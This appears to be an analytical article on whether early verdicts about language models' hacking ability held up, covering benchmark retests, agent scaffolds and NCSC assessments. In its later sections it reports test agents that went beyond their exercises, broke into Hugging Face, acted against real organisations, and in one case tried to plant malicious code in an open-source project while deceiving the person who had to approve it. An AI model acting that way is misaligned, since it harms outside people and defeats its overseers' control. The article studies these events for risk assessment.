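The lower-bound argument supports the view that the verdicts were wrong when issued, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever says "cannot". It does not show that any particular verdict was false, since a model that failed a poor test may also have failed a good one. People who think the verdicts were right for their date can accept the argument if they claim only that the test results were accurate, but it makes it much harder for them to claim that the models could not hack. Barnett and Thiergart partly support those who distrust test scores. They agree that test performance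 may not carry over to real tasks, but warn that a model may do much better in the real world than in the test.

### How the views fit the three standards

The table shows how someone holding each view would judge a typical early verdict.

| View | True as tested | True of the model | Still true of later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for their date | Yes | Mostly yes | No, but the verdict did not promise this |
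| Wrong when issued | Usually yes | Often no | No |
| Right about real attacks | Beside the point | Beside the point | Largely yes, if "can hack" means "does serious harm in practice" |

The first two views conflict only over whether the verdicts were true of the models, and each may be right about different verdicts. AISI's careful statement about five models in May 2024 is much easier to defend than OpenAI's sweeping one about GPT-4. The third view is compatible with either, since testers could have missed half of what GPT-4 could do without criminals ever finding a use for those abilities.

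### Where they truly disagree

Everyone accepts that the testers missed something, and the American and British institutes said so themselves. People disagree about how much they missed. If better testing had raised GPT-4o's score on school-level challenges from 19% to 25%, OpenAI's low rating would still look sound. A rise like the one in Meta's test, from 5% to 100%, would cast doubt on it. People can settle this only by retesting the old models, and they would have to agree on which tools a tester of the time should have thought to use.

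They also disagree about whether test results carry over to real attacks. That depends mainly on which step limits attackers. Higher test scores should lead to more attacks or worse ones if the limit is finding flaws and writing exploits. But if attackers are held back mainly by choosing targets, avoiding detection and turning access into money, models could improve a great deal on the tests without changing real attacks much. The limiting step probably differs between a criminal gang and a state. It may also change, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves named developments that would make them more worried, such as a freely available tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

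The last disagreement is over whether anyone could have predicted the change. Kang thought the pace of research made new developments hard to anticipate. Barnett and Thiergart gave a reason to expect surprises. Developers test for milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but the dangerous ones may follow before the next round of tests, or both may appear together. In April 2026 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), still expected the effect on exploit development to be a "step function" and not a "slow burn". But OpenAI's researchers had already warned in 2021 and 2022 that the risks would grow as models improved. They did not say how fast, so readers could not tell whether a verdict would last months or years.

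## Weak models or weak tests

Researchers can tell a weak model from a weak test by changing only the model or only the test. If the same model does much better on a better test, the first test was too weak. If a newer model does much better on the same test, the newer model is probably more capable. Few of the models behind the early verdicts have been carefully retested, and GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest example of one that has.

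### GPT-4 Turbo's second test

Meta concluded from *CyberSecEval 2* in April 2024 that language models were not likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. Each model received the source code of a small program and had to supply an input that would trigger its flaw. The model had to reply with only the answer, so it could not reason in writing, and it could not test and correct its answer. People who look for vulnerabilities often test and revise a guess many times.

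Glazunov and Brand first repeated the test with Meta's instructions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 on buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data into a part of its memory than that part can hold. Meta had reported 0.05. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, but this result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had not improved since Meta's test.

They then let the models reason at length and gave them tools to read the code, do calculations and watch the program run. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked the answers. They had been working on this system, called Naptime, since mid-2023, so the ideas behind it were available when Meta ran its test.

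The table gives the scores on buffer overflows. The scoring allows partial credit, so a score of 0.05 does not mean that a model solved one problem in twenty.

| Model | Meta's published score | Meta's instructions, 20 tries | With tools, 1 try | With tools, 10 tries | With tools, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
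| Gemini 1.5 Flash | none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores support the view that some verdicts were wrong when issued. Twenty tries at Meta's version of the test raised its score only to 0.20, all of it partial credit. Glazunov and Brand expected its score there to level off at around 0.50, however many tries it had. With tools and room to reason, it scored 0.71 on a single try and a perfect 1.00 with ten.

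GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores support the view that the verdicts were right for their date. It had the same tools and the same twenty tries but scored only 0.21, barely more than without the tools, so a much better test hardly changed its result. To benefit from the tools, a model has to ask for the right code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, all in one attempt. Smaller models could not do this reliably.

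The two models scored almost the same on Meta's version, 0.19 and 0.20 after twenty tries. With tools, their scores were 0.79 apart. Anyone using Meta's version to track progress would have seen hardly any difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. This is arguably a worse fault than giving a low score, because such tests are meant to provide warning when models improve. Glazunov and Brand likewise wrote that poor methods could cause testers to overlook a breakthrough.

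However, the gap between the models may be smaller than the table suggests. Meta's instructions did not tell the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability, and neither did Glazunov and Brand's at first. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after twenty tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly but reported no score for it. So even the improved test understated what some models could do. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not need the extra sentence, which suggests they were more capable.

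Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo was therefore accurate for the test as run but did not reflect the model's ability. Meta's broader conclusion has held up better, because Glazunov and Brand were almost as cautious. They called the models' work "admittedly rather basic" and wrote that "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. Every test program contained a flaw that the model always reached in the same way, whereas much of the work in real software is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker could control. People still helped Big Sleep choose where to look when it found its flaw in SQLite later that year.

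### Scores that were too high

Glazunov and Brand also found an error that made the models look better than they were. In a second set of problems, on more advanced kinds of memory corruption, the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with tools and twenty tries. But some of the programs also crashed for a trivial reason that the test's designers had not intended, so a model could get full credit without dealing with the difficult flaw.

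They removed the shortcut and ran the tests again. The table gives the scores with tools and twenty tries.

| Model | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The correction changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-4 Turbo had led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.16 but now trailed it slightly. The rise to 0.76 overstates how much Meta missed, because it includes points that GPT-4 Turbo earned through the shortcut.

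Much of the remaining rise came from better error detection rather than from the tools. On one try at the corrected problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with Meta's instructions. The score rose to 0.26 when Glazunov and Brand changed only how the software detected memory errors, and to 0.32 when they added reasoning and tools. On a single try, more than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from detecting errors that the model's answers had presumably been causing already.

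More tries helped less here than they had with buffer overflows. If the tries had been independent, a model that succeeds 32% of the time would succeed at least once in ten tries with probability

1 − (1 − 0.32)^10 ≈ 0.98.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.51 after ten tries and 0.55 after twenty. It was evidently solving some problems repeatedly and failing others every time, so a large share of the set was beyond it under those conditions. But this was not a firm limit on what models of the time could do, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected problems rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when Glazunov and Brand doubled the number of steps.

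Lenient tests have also caused confusion more recently. In 2026 the security company Aisle published a study that people cited as evidence that cheap models could match Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aisle tested only whether models could reason about an exploit, not whether they could build one. Aisle's researchers acknowledged that building one might take a model as capable as Mythos, but people who cited the study often left this out.

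### Palisade's retest of school-level challenges

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the research group Palisade did something similar in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024). They used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a high-school-level practice site. In earlier studies, Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 that Google DeepMind tried (29%), GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100, and a third team's agent had solved 72. Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 (95%).

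This comparison is less controlled than Project Zero's because the studies used different models and different numbers of challenges. Palisade left out 15 challenges that its agent could not fairly attempt, mostly because they depended on web pages that were no longer available. Counting those as failures would lower Palisade's score to 81%, nine points above the third team's. Palisade did not test Gemini, so its result does not show that DeepMind was wrong about that model.

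Palisade's own experiments are more useful because they tested some of the same models under different conditions. In the basic set-up, the model had 10 turns and saw only part of the record of its earlier work. In the improved one, it had 30 turns, a fuller record and more of the usual software. It also wrote down its reasoning before each action and made a plan partway through.

| Model and set-up | Attempts | Solved, out of 85 |
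|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4, basic | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview, basic | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, improved | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, improved, with o1-preview making the plan | 5 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, improved, with o1-preview making the plan | 5 | 71 |

In this case, the quality of the test made more difference than the choice of model. GPT-4o solved fewer than a third of the challenges with the basic set-up and more than nine in ten with the improved one. Extra attempts account for some of the gain, but GPT-4o did far better in five attempts with the improved set-up than in ten with the basic one. The much smaller GPT-4o mini, with o1-preview helping it plan, also beat GPT-4o's best score in the basic set-up.

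The improvements were all ordinary. Removing any one of them reduced the number of challenges solved by two to eight, so no single improvement explains the rise. Turtayev and colleagues argued that earlier testers could have brought out these abilities with little engineering.

They also worried that the models had seen the answers in training, since the challenges were public and the agent sometimes submitted a flag from a different challenge. When they asked it to guess the flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which they saw as a sign that the challenges were easy. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the set. But even if all nine counted as failures, the agent would still have solved 72 of 85. Memorisation also cannot easily explain why GPT-4o's score rose so much, because the model was the same throughout.

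Palisade's results make it hard to believe that GPT-4o could do no better on school-level problems than the 19% it solved in OpenAI's own tests. But Turtayev and colleagues went too far in saying that these results contradicted OpenAI's earlier research. OpenAI used different challenges, which may have been harder, and it had already allowed ten attempts of up to 30 rounds each, more than Palisade's basic set-up did. OpenAI's low rating of GPT-4o also rested on the model's near-total failure at college and professional level, which Palisade did not examine.

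### GPT-4 and known vulnerabilities

In their April 2024 study, the University of Illinois researchers tested the same GPT-4 agent with and without the public descriptions of 15 vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without. The agent had only 91 lines of code, so OpenAI could easily have built something like it for its own tests of GPT-4 a year earlier.

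The 87% counts a vulnerability as exploited if any of five attempts worked. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* reports a 40% success rate on a single attempt. Five attempts is a sensible measure because an attacker can usually try again, but the news coverage rarely mentioned the lower figure. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) emphasised the 87%, whereas ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* drew the opposite lesson by emphasising the 7%. Kang, one of the researchers, took a middle position, telling Dark Reading that GPT-4 did not yet offer anything "an expert human couldn't do".

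The most serious criticism came within days, from the security researcher Chris Rohlf. He pointed out that the agent could search the web, and he found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were only a few lines long and linked from the official database entry for the flaw. He thought GPT-4 had probably looked up the exploits and adapted them, which he considered useful automation but not the new ability the researchers had suggested. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one vulnerability without web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained.

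Web access also weakens the researchers' check for memorisation. GPT-4 succeeded on flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it can't have recalled the answers from training, but it could have read them online.

One of the group's own results fits Rohlf's explanation. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the correct vulnerability in five cases, a third of the total, but it exploited only one of them. If the descriptions had only told the agent where to look, it should have exploited more of the vulnerabilities it found by itself. They may also have told it what to search for. The researchers instead attributed the result to a shortage of context and to the agent's weakness at planning and exploring.

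GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited nothing, though they ran in the same agent with the same tools. Even if the task was only to find an existing exploit, adapt it and run it, only GPT-4 of these models could do it. Attackers also have web access, so it makes little difference to a company with unpatched software whether the model invented the exploit or found it.

Rohlf's criticism matters more for OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploitation. The Illinois study's apparent evidence against that claim was that two security scanners scored zero. But the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, which were of a kind the scanners did not handle, and they wrote that the scanners could not exploit vulnerabilities on their own, so the score of zero was largely guaranteed. A fairer comparison would have been with a person using a search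 engine and a collection of published exploits.

Other critics objected mainly to the secrecy. The group withheld its instructions to the model, citing ethics, but offered them on request. Rohlf replied that outsiders could not check the work and that publishing it would have put nobody at risk. Shanchieh Yang, a director of research at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Gregory (2024) that 87% "may be an overstatement" and that as a reviewer he would reject the claim as too general. He also said that the figure depended on the number of attempts, which the researchers had reported, and he reasonably asked for the code.

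In March 2025 the same laboratory published a larger test, *CVE-Bench*, this time with its code and data. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) collected 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications and used software to check whether each attack had worked. Given a description of each vulnerability and five attempts, the best agents exploited 13% of them. An agent of the kind used for Cybench exploited 2.5%, or one vulnerability. The new vulnerabilities were all critical and the agents were different, so the drop from 87% to 13% does not show that the first figure was false. But it fits Yang's objection that the claim was too general, because he expected results to depend on the kind of vulnerability.

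By 2026, newer models had made the argument over GPT-4 less relevant. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, starting from 18 recent Firefox security patches, built eight working exploits without human help. An attacker can see from a patch what the maintainers changed, but turning that into an exploit takes much more than copying a few published lines.

### Teams of agents

The Illinois group's team experiment, which Kang cited against the developers, tested whether a better scaffold could overcome GPT-4's difficulty without descriptions of the vulnerabilities. One copy of the model explored a website and made a plan, another assigned the work, and several specialised copies each tried one type of attack. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, June 2024) reported that the team's success rate was 33% on a single attempt and 53% within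 five. A single GPT-4 agent succeeded about a fifth as often as the team on one attempt.

The figures fell when the group revised the study. The peer-reviewed version, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), reported 42% within five attempts and 18% on one. It used the same version of GPT-4 but 14 vulnerabilities, two of them new. With so few, the difference between 53% and 42% is about two vulnerabilities. The fall on single attempts, from a third to 18%, is harder to dismiss.

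The main finding held after the revision. The team of agents still succeeded twice as often as a single agent when given five attempts, and about four times as often when given one. When the researchers removed the planner and picked the specialised agents at random, the success rate within five attempts fell to about a sixth of the full team's. All of these setups used the same model, so the difference came from the scaffold.

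Both versions partly answer Rohlf's main objection, because the researchers checked that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities, though they do not seem to have replied to him directly. Zhu and colleagues still withheld their code and instructions, and said that OpenAI had asked them to keep the agents confidential. They also adjusted the instructions for each vulnerability to include necessary details such as a user account, so the agents started with somewhat more information than "zero-day" suggests.

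### Different models under the same conditions

Better scaffolds can't explain differences between models that use the same scaffold. In both the Project Zero and Illinois experiments, GPT-4 did well and GPT-3.5 did badly with the same help. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy range, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

AISI's time-horizon measurements cover more models. To keep results comparable, AISI uses a simple scaffold and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, it estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A quantity that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of

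2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

in a year. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the models released before Mythos Preview is left out. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software engineering. It is less certain for long tasks, because AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and for many tasks it relied on experts' guesses about how long a person would need.

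The fixed budget probably makes progress look slower than it was, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. So the rise is good evidence that the models themselves improved. But it begins in late 2024, after most of the early verdicts, so it cannot show how good the models of 2023 were.

Scores on CVE-Bench rose even faster. In *CVE-Bench*'s first results, from March 2025, the better agents scored between 10% and 13%. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, testers used different set-ups, and the original version of the test had faults that affected its validity. These problems make the exact size of the rise uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

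Keeping test conditions fixed can also hide progress. When Zhu and colleagues put o3, a newer OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, into their team of agents, it exploited 36% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts, one vulnerability fewer than GPT-4, which exploited 42%. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the target website. The researchers had designed the team and its documents around GPT-4, and the design that helped GPT-4 seems to have misled o3. A tester who only reused the old setup might have concluded that hacking ability had not improved between the two models.

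It has also become harder to tell a better model from a better scaffold. Much of what Palisade added for GPT-4o was meant to make it think before acting. o1-preview does some of this without being told, and in Palisade's basic set-up it solved 49 challenges with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 26. Some of the progress in models since 2024 may therefore come from developers training them to do what a good scaffold used to make them do. This is a reason to check the verdict on an older model with the scaffold it needed rather than the plain one that suits its successors.

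### Two versions of one model

A score can also rise on a retest because the developer has changed the model. This happened with Mythos Preview, whose newer checkpoint did better than the earlier one on both of the ranges AISI had at the time.

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of ten attempts on The Last Ones, compared with 3 of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, but the evidence of improvement is more convincing because the newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed. AISI judged the newer version stronger and concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". A verdict that names only "Mythos Preview" can therefore be true of just one version.

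Some early verdicts apply to a different version of a model than the one later released under the same name. ARC tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, but OpenAI released a different version. Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its October 2024 upgrade, although the new model solved more of the British institute's tasks than its predecessor. Retesting an old verdict requires the exact version originally tested, which the developer may no longer offer.

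## Whether test results carry over to real attacks

Better testing can settle what a model is able to do in a laboratory. It can't settle whether the early verdicts are still right about real attacks, because that depends on what happens outside test settings. People who argue about it often mean different things by "AI can hack", and four claims need to be kept apart:

- A model can do a step of an attack, such as finding a flaw or writing an exploit.
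- A model can run an attack alone, from start to finish.
- Attackers use models.
- Models have raised the total harm that attacks cause.

Evidence about whether AI can do single steps of an attack, whether it can run a whole attack, whether criminals use it, or how much total harm it adds is often poor evidence about the others. Criminals may find a model useful even if it could never run an attack alone, and a developer may never release a model that could. All attackers might use AI without doing more harm than before, if it only saves them work they would have done anyway. Competitions, cyber ranges and counts of software flaws provide evidence about single steps and whole attacks, while people who still defend the early verdicts are mostly talking about total harm.

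### What the tests leave out

No person was watching for intruders on any of AISI's ranges, including Zero Energy, and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose each step of an attack has probability *d* of alerting someone who then stops it, and that the steps are independent. An attack of *n* steps goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *d*)^*n*.

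The Last Ones has 32 steps. If defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each step, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 52% of the time. If the chance is 5%, that falls to about 19%. The real chance is unknown because defenders miss or ignore many alerts, but even a small risk at each step adds up over a long attack.

By the same calculation, alert defenders do much more to protect their own company than to stop an attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished such an attack 60% of the time with nobody watching. A 5% risk of discovery at each step would cut that success rate to about 12%. Against 30 similar companies, the model would still succeed three or four times on average, and would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

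A few researchers have started adding defences to their tests. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems 15 real web applications to break into and eight simulated company networks to spread through. Some of the networks had protective software or honeypots (decoy machines meant to catch intruders). GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best, succeeding at 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The same model had sometimes finished The Last Ones.

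The defences can't explain all of these low scores, because only some of the networks had defences. The systems also overlooked less visible parts of the applications and did well on one run and badly on the next. But they did trip honeypots and leave warning signs, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". However, the systems sometimes got past the protective software, and they found a previously unknown flaw in a popular program that was not part of the test. GPT-5.5 is also an older model than the two that took over Zero Energy.

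Real networks are messy as well as defended. According to Irregular, high test scores had not led to a wave of fully automated break-ins by late 2025 mainly because models had trouble keeping track of a large network and recovering from dead ends. The Zero Energy results suggest that models have improved at this, though the network in that test was small. Models in these tests also don't have to choose a target.

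AISI concluded from its tests of Mythos Preview that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. If every leading model completes a range, the results don't show how those models would compare against a company that actively defends its network.

### What the tests may understate

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands, including token caps, plain scaffolds and the lack of human help. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more specific hints, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks. A person who knew something about the target could supply such hints. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, most of the people working with the AI agent got deeper into the network than the agent did alone.

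A model that scores low when working alone probably can't run an attack alone, but its score is a poor guide to how useful attackers will find it.

Tests with the safeguards switched off overstate what most attackers can do, since most attackers can't switch them off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to what attackers can get. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a July 2026 test of one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by AISI and its American counterpart. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

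Kimi K3 was much further behind the best closed models at building exploits. On 41 recent flaws in one piece of browser software, those models achieved the most serious outcome about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. So by the summer of 2026, a freely available model could occasionally take over a weakly defended network, but the hardest exploit work was still largely limited to models that their developers control.

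### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. It announced the campaign that November and said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from studying the targets to sorting the stolen data, and that people stepped in only at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

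Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey, call this the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory. They also cite independent analysts who objected that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The way the group organised the work was new, and so was the amount of it. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check its results.

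Irregular read the same facts more conservatively, stressing that people had chosen the targets, verified the results and made the key decisions. It described the model as making a skilled team more productive. Both descriptions can be accurate. The 80% to 90% figure measures the model's share of the work without accounting for how difficult each part was, and the remaining 10% to 20% included the parts that tests leave out.

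The source also calls for some caution, because Anthropic had the records of what its model did and outsiders have only its account. Woodward and Rogoyski complain more generally that AI developers mix product announcements with alarming statements about the products' dangers, including in cybersecurity. However, Anthropic was admitting that spies had misused its product for real intrusions, which a company seems unlikely to invent.

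The campaign shows that attackers use models for serious operations. It is partial evidence that a model can run an attack alone. It provides very little evidence about total harm, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI. The group was state-sponsored, so it could presumably have attacked at least some of them by ordinary means.

### Models under test that acted against real targets

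The best evidence that a model can attack a real system on its own comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. They found a previously unknown vulnerability on the way to Hugging Face's live systems.

Much of the press reported that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object because OpenAI's staff had told the models to find complicated ways through a computer system and had not reliably enforced any limits. That is a good point about who was to blame, but the models still showed their ability by getting into a real company's systems without a person guiding them.

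Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing login details that someone had left exposed. These incidents are therefore better evidence that models can exploit carelessness than that they can defeat good security.

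AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

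Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, out of its 43 (21%). That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not escaped from the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the test environment. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because in other runs an agent acted the same way when it had everything it needed. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with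 real people rather than characters in an exercise.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents the same day, and that some of the attempts on outside systems succeeded.

These episodes are evidence that models' hacking ability is not limited to artificial exercises. They are not evidence about how attackers use models, because no attacker was involved. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Its case shows the value of human defenders, which its ranges lack, although AISI warned that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several instances. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI's security staff noticed it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre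 (NCSC), told UKTN (2026) that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

### The NCSC's statements of March and December 2026

The NCSC sees both AISI's test results and reports of real attacks, so its statements are a useful check on whether what the tests found has carried over to practice.

In March 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it, the NCSC reported that the best public models had gone in 18 months from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. But no public model had finished the attack. Models did much worse in stages that their training data hardly covered, such as reverse engineering, and when they had to manage several processes at once. The NCSC also noted that the models'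 attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

The statement that no public model had finished the exercise was out of date within months. The exercise was apparently The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5, a public model, had finished it by May.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the results "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC now thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that did not meet its basic security standards. It told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather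 than days.

In about eight months, the NCSC had gone from reporting how models did in a simulation to judging that real companies were at risk. But it said the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and it still expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks. KBY Technologies adds that detection helps only if someone responds in time.

The December statement is a judgement about what models could do to real networks, and it relies heavily on one range that AISI had partly misconfigured. It does not report that anyone had used the Astra models in this way. The NCSC's statement of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is more relevant to actual use.

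The NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used AI hacking frameworks, scaffolds that security testers had built for authorised work. The attackers ran them on cheap open models or bought model access from illegal resellers. One framework was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

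None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The NCSC thought the frameworks gave attackers an advantage by being fast, cheap and thorough and by learning immediately from failure. The frameworks were also noisy, though the NCSC warned that later ones might not be. It said good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

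The attacks that the NCSC saw in November resembled the March description of noisy models that do well against weak defences more than they resembled the attack on Zero Energy. Attackers seem to be some way behind the best test results, as one would expect if they mostly use open models. AISI's results suggest that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to become comparable to the Astra models during 2027.

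### Whether total harm has risen

The evidence about total harm is much thinner. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. The announcement of a marked rise since September came three weeks later.

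These statements can both be true because they are about different quantities. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks stays the same, if attackers are switching to AI for work they used to do by hand. The total can also increase without much more damage if most of the new attacks fail. The NCSC did report some damage. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) says some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity. Neither article gives the number of attacks or an estimate of losses.

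It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. A framework that tries everything in quick succession is fairly easy to recognise, but someone who asks a chatbot to correct a script or translate an email leaves no trace of the chatbot on the victim's computers. A count of AI-assisted attacks will therefore include most of the crude cases and miss many of the subtle ones, and it may rise simply because investigators have learned what to look for.

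Defenders use the same models, which could reduce total harm. Horne said the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But a patch protects only the organisations that install it. Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more than defenders for now, because defenders can't yet rely on automated systems to respond to attacks.

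The table sets the main episodes against the four claims.

| Episode | Did steps of an attack | Ran an attack alone | Attackers used it | Raised total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Mostly, with people deciding at key points | Yes | Not shown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No attacker involved | One known intrusion |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Yes | Tried, but the most serious attempts failed | No attacker involved | No harm found |
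| Attacks the NCSC reported in November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Some downtime and footholds, no total |

### The early verdicts as claims about harm

Most of the early verdicts were about ability, so reading them as claims about harm is a stretch. Meta's verdict that models were not likely to disrupt attack and defence is the closest to a claim about harm, and it seems to have been right for the models of April 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the known misuse before 2025 as mostly help with familiar jobs, such as writing phishing messages, developing malware and researching targets. OpenAI's low cyber rating for GPT-4o holds up for the same reason. This evidence is not strong, because the use of AI in an attack often goes unseen, but nothing in the public record contradicts either verdict.

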